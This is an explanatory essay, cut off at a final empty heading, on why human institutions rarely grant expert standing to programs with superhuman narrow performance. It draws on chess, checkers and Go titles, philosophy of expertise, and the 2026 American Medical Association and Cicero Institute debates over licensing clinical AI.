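# Why superhuman narrow performance fails to earn expert standing in human institutions

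## What expert standing is and how an institution grants it

Computer programs have played chess better than the best humans since the late 1990s. In studies published since about 2019, some programs have matched or beaten specialist doctors at finding breast cancer on mammograms. These are examples of narrow performance, a measured result at one bounded task. A person with the same results could usually expect a title, or a post in which other people act on their advice. The bodies that grant these titles and posts, such as chess federations, medical boards and the authorities that admit lawyers to practice, have rarely granted them to programs.

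Those bodies give a person expert standing, the position of someone whose judgment others may act on. It combines a title, permission to act, reliance by others and accountability for mistakes. These can quite easily occur separately, but people tend to speak of them as one thing because a successful professional has them all at once. Much of the argument about machines depends on which of them a machine lacks.

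### One radiologist's standing, taken apart

A radiologist in a US hospital, a doctor who interprets medical images, has expert standing. Her title is a certificate from the American Board of Radiology, and her permission is a state licence, without which she cannot legally practise. Surgeons operate on the strength of her reports. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) treats the final written report as the definitive means of communicating with the referring doctor. If she misses a tumour, the patient can sue. About 37% of the radiologists in a 2016 American Medical Association survey had been sued at least once, according to *An Evolution of Reporting*, an article on errors in radiology.

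A US medical licence does not depend on a specialty certificate. The *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, published by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the licensing bodies, describes licences as "undifferentiated". A state permits a doctor to practise medicine in general and does not strictly require certification in any specialty. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) counted 1,082,187 licensed physicians, of whom 84% had a specialty certificate and roughly 173,000 did not. New radiologists are normally licensed but uncertified for a time, because their last examination comes a year or more after their hospital training ends. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Residency Letter for Residency Graduates of 2014 or Later* explains how they may read mammograms independently in the meantime. One condition is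 that they have already interpreted 240 mammographic examinations.

A title without permission is just as ordinary. *A Guide to the Essentials of a Modern Medical Practice Act*, a template for state legislatures, locates the practice of medicine where the patient is. Under a law on that model, a certified radiologist in Ohio may not simply read the scan of a patient in Texas; she needs permission from Texas as well. (About a quarter of US physicians hold licences in more than one state.)

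Reliance is the least formal part of expert standing. A doctor may have a licence and still have no one who relies on her judgment. Pope notes in a 2018 packet of health-law readings that specialty certification is legally voluntary, but that doctors often need it to get a job or hospital privileges. But a surgeon can also describe a puzzling scan to a radiologist who gave up her licence years ago, and change the plan because of her answer.

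Of the parts of expert standing, answerability varies most from country to country. In Norway, a national compensation system handles patients' claims, so a patient can seek redress without suing a particular doctor. *Malpractice claims for pancreatic cancer in Norway* found that patients filed 148 claims over that disease between 2015 and 2024, and that the system approved 33, with radiology involved in 18 of them. Answerability also doesn't depend on having the other parts of standing. Someone who reads scans for money without a certificate or licence can still end up in court over any harm they cause and over the missing licence.

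### Why a layperson needs a credential

Most people who need an expert cannot tell who is good. A credential, a formal mark of competence such as a title or degree, is a way around this problem. If surgeons could tell who reads scans best and rely on that person, a certificate would seem unnecessary.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could be justified in believing one expert over another when the two disagree. An expert, for Goldman, has a large stock of true beliefs in some field and also the skill to apply it to new questions there. Having a reputation for expertise is a different matter, since a reputation can be undeserved. Much of what experts assert is "esoteric", by which Goldman means that a layperson cannot establish from personal knowledge whether it is true. Often the layperson cannot tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion either.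 What remains is to judge the speakers. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for doing so:

- how well each rival answers the other's arguments
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of the rivals' competence, including the credentials they have granted
- each rival's interests and biases
- each rival's track record

All of these can mislead. Fluent debaters look better informed than they are. Interests are fairly easy to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But a bias that a whole field shares is very hard for an outsider to see.

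Goldman gives a short proof that the appeal to numbers is weaker than it looks. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H. How much X's belief should influence a layperson depends on the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if H were false.

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)

Now a second expert, Y, agrees. The layperson should multiply the first ratio by another one:

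P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not-H)

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, this second ratio equals 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence beyond X's own opinion. A guru with a thousand obedient disciples therefore provides only one opinion. Much the same is true of a thousand copies of a program that all give the same answer for the same reasons.

A credential is a form of appraisal by other experts. Certifiers grant it when they are satisfied that a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so it reflects agreement with the certifiers and is as reliable as their judgment. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had a great many credentials but very doubtful expertise.

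Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. He argues that laypeople can check some past answers without sharing the expert's knowledge, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain at another. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the fault can see that the engine now starts. Once laypeople have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people whom those experts train and vouch for. A credential spares everyone else the checking, which matters because most people never get the chance to do it. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research a witness's past predictions.

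Some philosophers doubt that any of this works. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that laypeople cannot settle an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, but argues for also giving up Goldman's problem of how they can decide which expert to trust. If that is right, institutions matter more, because they would be doing a job that individuals can't do even in part.

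On Goldman's account, narrow performance ought to count for a lot, because it is a track record, and often a better documented one than any human professional could produce. But it does not establish the other half of his definition, the ability to deal with new questions across a whole field. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes expertise, which requires passing some absolute threshold of knowledge, from "epistemic authority", which a source has over a particular person by being better placed to know. A program could therefore be an authority for a family doctor on whether a mammogram shows cancer without being an expert in radiology. Even this is disputed, because on some accounts an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Trust also has a moral side. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) draws on a tradition in which people who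 invite others to depend on them owe them not only competence but also honesty and conscientiousness, which an accuracy score does not measure.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Goldman treats expertise mainly as true belief and the skill to use it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) instead distinguished contributory expertise, enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do it.

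Collins and Evans's main example shows that people can have a lot of real ability and little formal recognition. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Local sheep farmers knew how their animals grazed and how rainwater moved over the fells, and had long lived beside a nuclear plant. On some points they knew more than the government's scientists, but they had no certificates, and the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans simply call the farmers experts. They drop the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms, since a layman is by definition not an expert. The phrase also makes it sound as if anyone could be an expert.

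Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise revisited I* that a person can come to understand a practice fully by spending enough time in conversation with practitioners, without ever doing it. They call this interactional expertise. After nearly a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves, Collins took a test in which judges compared his written answers with a real physicist's, and he passed as one of them. The test was limited because the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove giveaways of style. Still, institutions routinely depend on this kind of understanding. Peer reviewers assess work they could not have carried out, and some sports coaches never played the sport.

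Yet Collins did not think his ability entitled him to a say in the physics. He saw the reason as sociological. He could follow the argument and even press the project's director on a weak point, but he was there as an analyst and the director was there as a scientist. By his own account, he had demonstrated competence but no standing, so the gap between the two is not specific to machines.

The distinction also separates two kinds of program. A chess engine can play chess but cannot discuss it, while a language model may talk fluently about surgery without ever having operated. Collins long maintained that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them, meaning bring them up in a community of speakers. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) makes a related case with a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about three doors. Language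 models and people gave starkly different answers to it. The paper also predicts that the models will soon answer as people do, so the experiment is rather weak evidence about what models can do. Its main claim is that the models' good answers come from the humans whose talk they absorb.

### How a person earns a credential, and keeps it

Radiology shows how much evidence an institution can require before it certifies someone. The American Board of Radiology's *Get Certified in Diagnostic Radiology (DR)* sets out the route. After medical school, a candidate spends a year in general clinical training and then four years as a resident, a doctor who practises under supervision. After 36 months of residency, the candidate takes a three-day computer examination, which lasts about five and a half hours a day and has a fixed pass mark. In 2026, 93% of the 1,598 residents taking it for the first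 time passed. At least a year after residency, the candidate takes another examination, which covers communication and ethics as well as images. After 2027, the board will replace this later examination with seven 25-minute oral examinations, each one-on-one with a different examiner.

Oral examinations make sense on both of the accounts above. The examiner can judge the answers directly, which Goldman's layperson cannot do. Collins and Evans hold that everyone who can do the work can also talk about it, so a candidate who can't discuss a case is probably not fit to handle one. But Collins's own success among the physicists shows that someone can talk well about work they can't do, which is one reason to require years of supervised work as well.

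Admission to the profession is a separate step, and state boards consider more than knowledge. They ask about an applicant's physical, mental and moral fitness, and many run criminal background checks, according to FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*. After licensing a doctor, they can investigate complaints, hold hearings, and impose fines, public reprimands, probation, suspension or revocation (FSMB, *About Physician Discipline*). Specialty boards also withdraw certificates from doctors whose conduct endangers patients, according to their umbrella body, the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2022).

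States can relax the route to a medical licence when doctors are scarce. By July 2025, 17 had passed laws opening a path for doctors who trained and practised abroad but never did a US residency. A national commission advising the states wants these doctors to work under supervision on a provisional licence before they get a full one. A computer program can easily sit the written exams, but it is much less clear what would count as its moral fitness, or what it would lose by a reprimand.

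### What an institution can do with a machine that outperforms people

An institution faced with a machine that outperforms people at a narrow task can refuse it any title and perhaps bar members from using it. It can create a separate category, much as many state boards license physician assistants alongside doctors without calling them doctors. It can authorise the machine for a single function. Or it can leave the machine without formal status while members use it anyway, which requires no decision.

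Authorising an AI system to perform a function doesn't settle how much of the decision it makes. Assistive AI advises a person who decides, while autonomous AI produces an output that takes effect without a person approving each case. Many institutions require sign-off, which means a named person must approve the output before it takes effect. The system may then make the judgment, while the person holds the title and is accountable for the decision.

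There are five main explanations for why institutions so seldom grant machines the whole of expert standing. (A dissenting view holds that the premise is partly wrong, since machines with checkable results often have authority already and merely lack the title.)

1. Titles are for human competitors, so a chess program's strength gives it no more claim to a grandmaster's title than a motorcycle's speed gives it to a sprinter's medal.
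2. An expert must be answerable for mistakes, and a patient cannot sue a machine, nor can a medical board discipline one.
3. A high test score is not the whole job, because a radiologist does a great deal besides the task on which researchers compare her with a program.
4. Professions are protecting their territory, and lawyers, who have a large say in who may practise law, have an interest in keeping competitors out.
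5. People distrust machine judgment, and some prefer a human's advice even when the machine is more accurate.

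## Chess, checkers and Go, and the view that titles are for human competitors

One explanation for the missing titles is that a title is a rank among human competitors. A chess federation may accept that a program plays better than anyone alive and still refuse to make it a grandmaster, because the federation's titles record how people have done against other people.

The conditions for becoming a grandmaster fit this view well. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, set them out in title regulations in force since January 2024. Players usually qualify through "norms", which are outstanding tournament results. A norm normally requires at least nine games against opponents with an average rating of at least 2380, and a performance at the level of a player rated 2600. At least a third of the opponents, and never fewer than three, must be grandmasters. The opponents must also normally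 include players from at least two foreign federations. Once a player has norms covering 27 games and has reached a rating of 2500, the player's national federation applies for the title.

A high finish in a championship can be enough to earn a title. Under FIDE's *Table for Direct Titles effective from 1 January 2026*, a player who reaches the last eight of the Women's World Cup becomes a woman grandmaster if she meets a minimum rating. None of these conditions refers to computers, but they are written for human players, because most of them concern whom the player has faced and where those opponents came from.

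Even among humans, titles don't always match playing strength, so a program's lack of a title doesn't mean it plays worse than titled players. FIDE's titles last for life, however badly the holder later plays. Winter's *Chess Grandmasters*, a collection of historical notes, quotes a 1988 letter in which the English grandmaster Nigel Short complained that 56 grandmasters had ratings below 2450, then the minimum for earning the title. Winter also found that Anatoly Dozorets, the 20th strongest player in the United States on the January 1988 rating list, was neither a grandmaster nor an international master, the title one step below.

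The title of grandmaster, however, is not much like a rank, because nobody can lose it by playing badly. One of Winter's correspondents compared it to a doctor's or lawyer's degree, which shows what someone has accomplished, not how good they are now. "World champion" is clearly a rank among rivals, but "grandmaster" is partly a certificate of past results, which a program could in principle produce.

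### How far ahead the programs are

Chess players have a separate measure of strength, the rating, which comes from a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

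Suppose a human rated 2850, roughly the level of the best players, plays an engine (a chess-playing program) rated 3600. The difference is 750 points, and 10^(750/400) is about 75, so the human's expected score per game, E, is 1/76, or about 0.013. Over 100 games the human can expect about 1.3 points, which is two or three draws and no wins.

This calculation wrongly treats 2850 and 3600 as points on the same scale. Engines get their ratings by playing other engines, in separate pools. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating in a pool would leave all the predictions within that pool unchanged. Only many games between humans and engines could show how the two scales line up, and strong players now have little reason to play them.

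The formula is also least reliable for very lopsided matches. It agrees closely with the conversion table in FIDE's title regulations when the rating difference is moderate. A score of 76% corresponds to 202 points in the table and about 200 by the formula. For a score of 1%, however, the table gives 677 points and the formula nearly 800. The 1.3 points are therefore a rough illustration, although there is no serious doubt about which side would win.

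### Chess programs with human ratings

Chess programs now have their own rating pool, but in the 1980s they played in ordinary American tournaments and earned ratings from the US Chess Federation (now US Chess) under much the same conditions as people.

Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, was the first computer to become a chess master. A developer of the rival program Cray Blitz recalled in a forum thread, *Question about Program called Belle*, that Belle received its certificate in 1983. The chess federation evidently applied the same requirements to computers as to people, which were a rating of at least 2200 over at least 24 tournament games. Cray Blitz had a higher rating than Belle at the time, about 2250, but did not qualify because it was about five games short.

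In 1988, HiTech, a chess computer from Carnegie Mellon University, won the Pennsylvania state championship with 4.5 points out of 5, in a field of 46 that included eight masters. Berliner (1988), in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, estimated its new rating at 2405, just above the 2400 needed for senior master, though the federation still had to check the figure. HiTech had also finished first in 1987, which led to an argument about whether a computer could be state champion. The organisers wrote into the 1988 rules that it could, but they still withheld the $400 first prize, and HiTech was not supposed to get the trophy either. Ed Formanek, the top seed, whom HiTech had beaten in the last round, gave it the trophy he had won.

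Berliner estimated that about a third of players used their right to refuse a game against a computer. Others collected HiTech's games and studied them for weaknesses.

The American rules for computers eventually became quite detailed, and US Chess' *2023 Delegates Call* (2023), the agenda for its annual meeting, reprints them in full. The owner of an experimental program could register it as a member for the same dues as a person. The program could play in rated tournaments and earn an official rating, and it received a subscription to *Chess Life*. Organisers had to advertise in advance that computers might enter, and at those tournaments a player could not object to facing one. Computers could win only prizes meant for them, and organisers distributed the rest as though no computer had entered.

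FIDE adopted a similar rule on prizes in 1993. Under its *Playing Rules for Computers*, a computer in a human tournament can receive only special computer prizes, if there are any. A human operator sits at the board as "the computer's player" and must follow all of its instructions.

The same 2023 agenda contained a motion to delete the American rules altogether. Its sponsors argued that the federation should rate only games between humans. US Chess recorded the motion as passed, so a program can no longer earn the rank that Belle held. The federation's *Official Rules of Chess* (2025) lists the deletion among the changes for 2024.

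### Tinsley, Chinook and a second world title

Checkers officials had to decide whether a program could play for the world championship, a harder question than whether to give it a rating. In 1990 the American Checker Federation let Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, enter the US championship. Chinook lost no games and finished second to Marion Tinsley, the reigning world champion, who lost only five games between 1950 and 1992. The tournament was the qualifier for the world championship, so Chinook earned the right to challenge Tinsley for the title. No computer had previously qualified to play for a world championship in any game.

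The American federation and its English counterpart refused to sanction the match, saying that they did not want a computer playing for a human title. But Tinsley wanted to play. He had told the Chinook team that he was bored with human opponents, who gave him no real opposition, and he relished the program's aggressive style. Schaeffer, who led the team, recalls in *Man Versus Machine* considerable debate inside both federations. He and Tinsley agreed to the match before either federation had reached a final decision, and they signed a contract in October 1991. Tinsley resigned his title so that he could play. The federations then hurriedly created a new one, the man-machine world championship, for the best human against the best computer.

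Tinsley won the first match against Chinook, in London in August 1992, by four wins to two with 33 draws. They met again in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of ill health and gave up the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died the following April. Chinook became champion by forfeit, and it never won a match against Tinsley over the board. It kept the title by drawing a match with Don Lafferty, probably the second-best human player, and then beat him in January 1995 by one win to none, with 31 draws.

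The human checkers championship continued despite Chinook's strength. Derek Oldbury, who had taken over the title when Tinsley resigned it, lost a test match to Chinook in April 1994 by three wins to none, with nine draws. After Chinook beat Lafferty, both federations recognised the program's man-machine title and continued to plan a human-only championship between Lafferty and Ron King. Chinook's record against King was seven wins, nine draws and no losses. This is good evidence for the view that titles are for human competitors, because checkers players knew that a program could beat the likely champions and still wanted to know which human was best.

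In other respects the American federation treated Chinook much like a player. It put the program first on its rating list, at 2712, with King next at 2632. Under Elo's formula, an 80-point lead gives an expected score of about 61%. At the 1994 US championship, a computer decided a world champion's game for the first time. Tinsley was still trying to win, but officials ruled the game a draw based on Chinook's endgame database, a stored list of positions with their correct results.

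### An honorary rank in Go, and a score without a medal

In March 2016, South Korea's Go association awarded an honorary ninth dan, the highest rank in the game, to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. AlphaGo was then leading the Korean champion Lee Sedol, who held the same rank, 3–1 in a five-game match. According to AFP's *Google's AlphaGo gets 'divine' Go ranking* (2016), the certificate had the serial number 001 because no person or machine had received an honorary professional dan before. The citation praised AlphaGo's "sincere efforts" to master the game's Taoist foundations.

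AlphaGo also won the last game. DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016) reports that Go Ratings, an unofficial website, now ranked it fourth in the world, one place above Lee. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human, 3–0, and the Chinese Go association also awarded it a professional ninth dan. DeepMind retired it from competition right after.

In 2025, coordinators of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, marked solutions from a Google DeepMind model and confirmed a score of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its own models, whose solutions were marked by former medallists. Neither model was a contestant, and the medals went to the students.

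### Why weaker machines got ranks that stronger ones cannot

The US federation made Belle a master, which suggests that titles are not inherently reserved for humans. The record suggests instead that institutions are fairly relaxed about honouring a program when no human competitor loses anything, and much more careful when one does. Belle's certificate did not affect any human master's standing, and AlphaGo's ninth dan took nothing from Lee. But a world championship has only one holder, and prize money that goes to a program does not go to a player. Since the Olympiad gives medals to only about half its contestants, a medal for a model could also deprive a student of one. Pennsylvania is a partial exception, because its organisers gave HiTech a title that would otherwise have gone to one of the four people who tied for second, though they kept the prize money for humans.

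This principle doesn't explain why US Chess later stopped rating programs, since a rating takes nothing from anyone either. The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the programs had become too strong. Members of a US Chess forum looked up the old records in a thread called *No Computers Allowed (TLA)*. The last computer to play a human in a rated tournament seems to have done so in June 1995, two years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. The last computer membership expired in 2001. Owners had stopped bringing their machines, and nobody had used the federation's rules for computers for decades by the time it deleted them.

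One member of the *No Computers Allowed* thread thought that tournaments had once been the only way for developers to find out how strong their programs were. Another said that customers wanted a reliable rating before they bought a chess computer. Today a developer can run a new program against other engines. Ratings from play against humans were useful mainly for measuring a program's strength, so they lost their purpose once there was a better way to measure it.

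Strength helps explain why the machines are unlikely to be welcome back. Belle, rated about 2200, was an even match for an ordinary master, so the result of a game was informative about both players. A human will lose to an engine rated 3600, so the result gives almost no information about how well the human plays. An engine would also distort most large tournaments, where each player meets only a few of the others, because whoever happened to face it would lose a point that their rivals kept. One forum member expected many entrants to withdraw if a program like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's chess-playing successor, entered, costing the organiser thousands of dollars.

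But players and officials objected to machines well before the machines were unbeatable. When a third of players were refusing to face computers, HiTech had scored one point in eight games against the country's top 50. The checkers federations turned down a program that went on to lose to Tinsley. People who refuse a beatable opponent because it is a machine seem to think the contest requires human players, as this view predicts. Some of them may have disliked computers, or expected machines to become unbeatable. (Berliner, extrapolating from HiTech's progress, expected a computer world champion by 1998.) The record doesn't clearly show which of these motives they had.

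### Whether an honorary rank counts as expert standing

AlphaGo's ninth dan was little more than a title. It never got the program into a professional tournament. Professionals studied AlphaGo's games closely, but they would have done so without the title.

Chess players have long regarded honorary titles as second best. An older FIDE handbook listed "Honorary Grandmaster" separately from the ordinary title, and the 2024 regulations recognise only titles for play. In 1985 FIDE made the English player and writer Harry Golombek a grandmaster, late in his life. Winter found the paperwork unclear about what kind of title it was, but Golombek liked to stress that it was not honorary and called it a belated recognition of his results in the 1940s. His insistence suggests that the word "honorary" probably takes a good deal away from AlphaGo's rank as well.

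Chinook had a better claim to expert standing. It had a title that both federations recognised and permission to play for it, and officials relied on its database to decide a game. But it could not be held accountable. FIDE can strip a human grandmaster of the title for cheating in the tournaments that earned it, but a program has no career that such a penalty could damage. The team had found errors in an earlier version of the database, and if the version officials consulted had been wrong about Tinsley's position, his complaint would have been against those officials.

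### Why the argument is weaker for professions

A chess game between two people produces nothing that anyone else needs. Spectators value it because people are playing, so better moves from a machine would not improve it. A patient who has a mammogram, however, wants to know whether she has cancer, and her radiologist's standing among other radiologists matters to her only as evidence of whether the answer is right. If a program gives better answers, refusing to use it may harm her, whereas nobody was harmed in that way because Chinook could not play for the human title.

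Most professional certificates are awarded for meeting a standard, not for beating other candidates. The first examination for US radiologists has a fixed pass mark, so one candidate's passing doesn't make it harder for another to pass. The argument that titles are for human competitors does hold for the few things professionals compete for, such as training posts and research prizes. A hospital that reserves its training posts for people is not thereby judging how well a program reads scans.

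Medical licences are usually required in order to protect patients, so an objection to licensing a program has to be about patients too. A defender of the view might reply that a certificate also marks membership of a community, and that a profession may choose its own members, as a chess club does. That seems right for the club, but it doesn't address the protection of patients.

The same division exists in chess. FIDE also gives titles to trainers, who help other people play better. Players already use engines to measure the quality of human games, and a pupil choosing a coach has no obvious reason to care whether the coach could win a medal. If FIDE refused a trainer's title to a program that taught well, it would have to show that the program was a worse teacher than human trainers, or that pupils need something from a coach that a program cannot give. The fact that the program is not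 a human competitor would not justify the refusal.

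## Medical licensing and the view that an expert must be answerable for mistakes

A medical board that refuses to license an accurate program needs a reason that concerns patients, and the usual one is that patients need someone to hold to account when care goes wrong. On this view, a program could be more accurate than every doctor in the country and still not qualify, because nobody can question it, discipline it, sue it or strike it off.

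### MYCIN, a program that matched the specialists

In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It worked from about 500 rules written with the help of specialists. One of them was roughly this: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), has the shape of a rod and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN asked the doctor questions, applied whichever rules fitted the answers, and combined their weights. Two rules that supported the same conclusion with weights a and b gave a combined weight of

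a + b(1 − a)

so 0.6 and 0.5 together made 0.8. If the doctor wondered why MYCIN had asked something, typing WHY brought up the rule it was trying to apply.

Victor Yu and colleagues published the best-known test of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. They collected ten treatment plans for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One plan was MYCIN's and five came from Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. A doctor in specialist training, a resident and a medical student each wrote one, and the last was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the plans without knowing who or what had written them.

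The judges found MYCIN's plans acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, the treatments the patients had received scored 57.5%, and the student scored 30%. Each percentage comes from only 80 ratings (eight judges and ten cases), so MYCIN beat the best faculty member by 52 acceptable ratings to 50. This is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists at this task, but not that it was better. The judges rejected even MYCIN's plans in about a third of their ratings, which suggests that specialists disagreed a good deal about the right treatment.

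MYCIN never entered routine use, and the practical obstacles were probably enough to prevent it. The program ran on a large shared computer, covered only a few kinds of infection, and required a doctor to type in the patient's details by hand, which could easily take twenty minutes or more. People sometimes blame the law instead, because doctors and lawyers did worry about who would be responsible if a patient died on the program's advice. But MYCIN never got far enough for anyone to have to decide that, so it is rather weak evidence that a lack of accountability keeps accurate machines out of medicine.

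### What a licence does after a state grants it

A medical licence records what a doctor has already done, which is most of what a certificate does, but it also gives the state power over her future practice. Medical boards can fine her, suspend or revoke her licence, demand her records and question her under oath. In many states they can also order her to have a medical or psychiatric examination. She has to renew the licence at least every few years, usually with proof of continuing education.

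Since 1990 a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank, has collected reports of malpractice payments and serious disciplinary actions against doctors. Hospitals must check it before they let a doctor treat patients there, and every two years afterwards. A surgeon who loses her licence in Ohio therefore can't easily hide that from a hospital in Texas.

The case for answerability starts from the fact that no examination covers every patient a doctor will meet, so some of her mistakes will be of a kind nobody foresaw. When one happens, somebody has to find out what went wrong, compensate the patient and try to prevent a repeat. The law can make a doctor take part in all of this because she owed the patient a duty and has a career and money to lose. The risk of losing them also gives her a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. It can't deter a program, which has no career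 or money and no reason to care about either.

This argument applies even to excellent programs, because they will still sometimes harm patients. Greater accuracy only makes such harm rarer, so a company can't answer the argument by publishing another benchmark result.

It is less clear how well licensing does all this for human doctors. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, found that between 2017 and 2019 even the most active board, Kentucky's, took serious action against only about 2.3 doctors per thousand each year. Studdert and colleagues reported in 2016 that about 1% of US doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims over a decade, which suggests that boards let many repeat offenders keep practicing. Defenders of licensing can argue that the threat of discipline matters more than its use, which may well be true but is hard to measure.

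### The American Medical Association's position in 2026

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, lobbies the states, which issue medical licences. Its delegates considered three resolutions on autonomous AI at their June 2026 meeting. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) proposed a model law to prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI "providers" to hold independent licences. Another resolution called for a ban on AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. The third accepted that an appropriate body should license autonomous clinical AI, provided that the AI worked under a doctor's direct supervision.

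The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) records that a committee recommended the ban and that the delegates replaced it with milder language. That language requires autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and to have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. The delegates also ordered a study of how states might license such systems.

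The AMA has often defended this position by appealing to accountability. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, which it published in August 2026, accepts that technology will take over individual tasks but holds that patients will still rely on doctors for "accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. In June, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected to insurers' use of AI as an "unaccountable black box", according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

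Whyte has also made a different argument, about how much of a doctor's job a program can do. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports his reply to an article claiming that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments. Whyte doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine, and called medicine "an art". Someone could accept either this argument or the one about answerability without accepting the other.

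In October the AMA published a framework for AI systems that take on clinical functions themselves. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, gives the framework's main principle that a system should get authority over patient care only on good evidence, and keep it only while it continues to perform well. A footnote defines the framework's term "licensure" as permission for a system "to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and says it is not a licence to practise medicine. A program might therefore get authority to adjust blood-pressure drugs, for example, without becoming a doctor.

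In November the AMA announced a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". In the press release, the AMA described a "clear line" between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine, and told readers not to call AI "doctor".

The October and November positions are compatible, since an organisation can let a machine do part of a doctor's work and still refuse it a doctor's licence. The October framework is harder to reconcile with the June language, because a system that acts only at the direction of the treating physician hasn't earned much authority of its own.

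An older AMA policy, reprinted with Tyroch's resolution, has a similar difficulty. It requires a "qualified human" at set points in clinical decisions, and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This makes sense when the physician is at least as good as the program. If the program is better, the policy has it supervised by someone who would do the work worse.

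### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license clinical AI as a new kind of healthcare provider. The first version of its proposal, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), appeared in January and summed up the idea as "Instead of regulating code, we regulate the service." Providers would have to carry the equivalent of malpractice insurance and post a bond to guarantee that money is available if they harm someone.

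The Cicero Institute gives two main reasons for licensing AI clinical services. Its July memo, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), describes licences as an alternative to the bans and heavy restrictions that states such as California, Colorado and Illinois are considering. Its August text, *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), adds that health insurance has no way to pay for an unlicensed AI service, so companies have to either charge patients cash, which shuts out the poor, or sell their technology to doctors as an aid.

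Version 2.1, which the institute posted on September 25, 2026, works as follows, according to Nonalgorithmic:

- A company applies for a licence to deliver care through AI, which may diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case.
- The state has 90 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence on the strength of its own sworn statement.
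- The provisional licence lasts two years. The company moves to a full one when its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".
- When a patient relies on the service, a provider–patient relationship exists, with the legal duties that follow from one.

The performance test takes its wording from negligence law, which judges doctors against a standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonable professional. That is a fairly low standard for a machine marketed as better than people. The provisional licence requires even less, because if the agency is slow or understaffed, a company could start treating patients before anyone has checked its evidence. The provisional licences proposed for foreign-trained doctors would instead keep them under supervision until they have shown what they can do.

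The act also bars a state from adopting a rule that materially narrows what AI providers may do unless an advisory board appointed by the governor approves it by a two-thirds vote. No other licensing board may restrict reliance on the providers' services. The act caps the damages that companies in its trial programme owe for harms such as pain and suffering. Each company names a physician as its medical director, but that physician isn't automatically liable for what the AI does.

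Earlier versions of the proposal failed this year in Idaho and Iowa. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice" to issue the licences. The *Clinical AI Services Act* is a draft of the proposal for the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network of state legislators that circulates model bills. *Healthcare workers warn*, from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union that also represents nurses, reports objections from nurses and physicians who fear weaker protection for patients. They also have jobs at stake.

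Cicero and the AMA are closer than their slogans suggest, since neither wants to give a program a medical licence. The AMA would authorise a system to perform a function, while Cicero would license the company that runs it. In the Iowa bill, as printed by the Iowa Legislature, the licence holder is "a corporate or legal entity", as it is in Cicero's latest version. The two sides mainly disagree about how much a doctor must control and who can set limits.

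### Licensing the program itself

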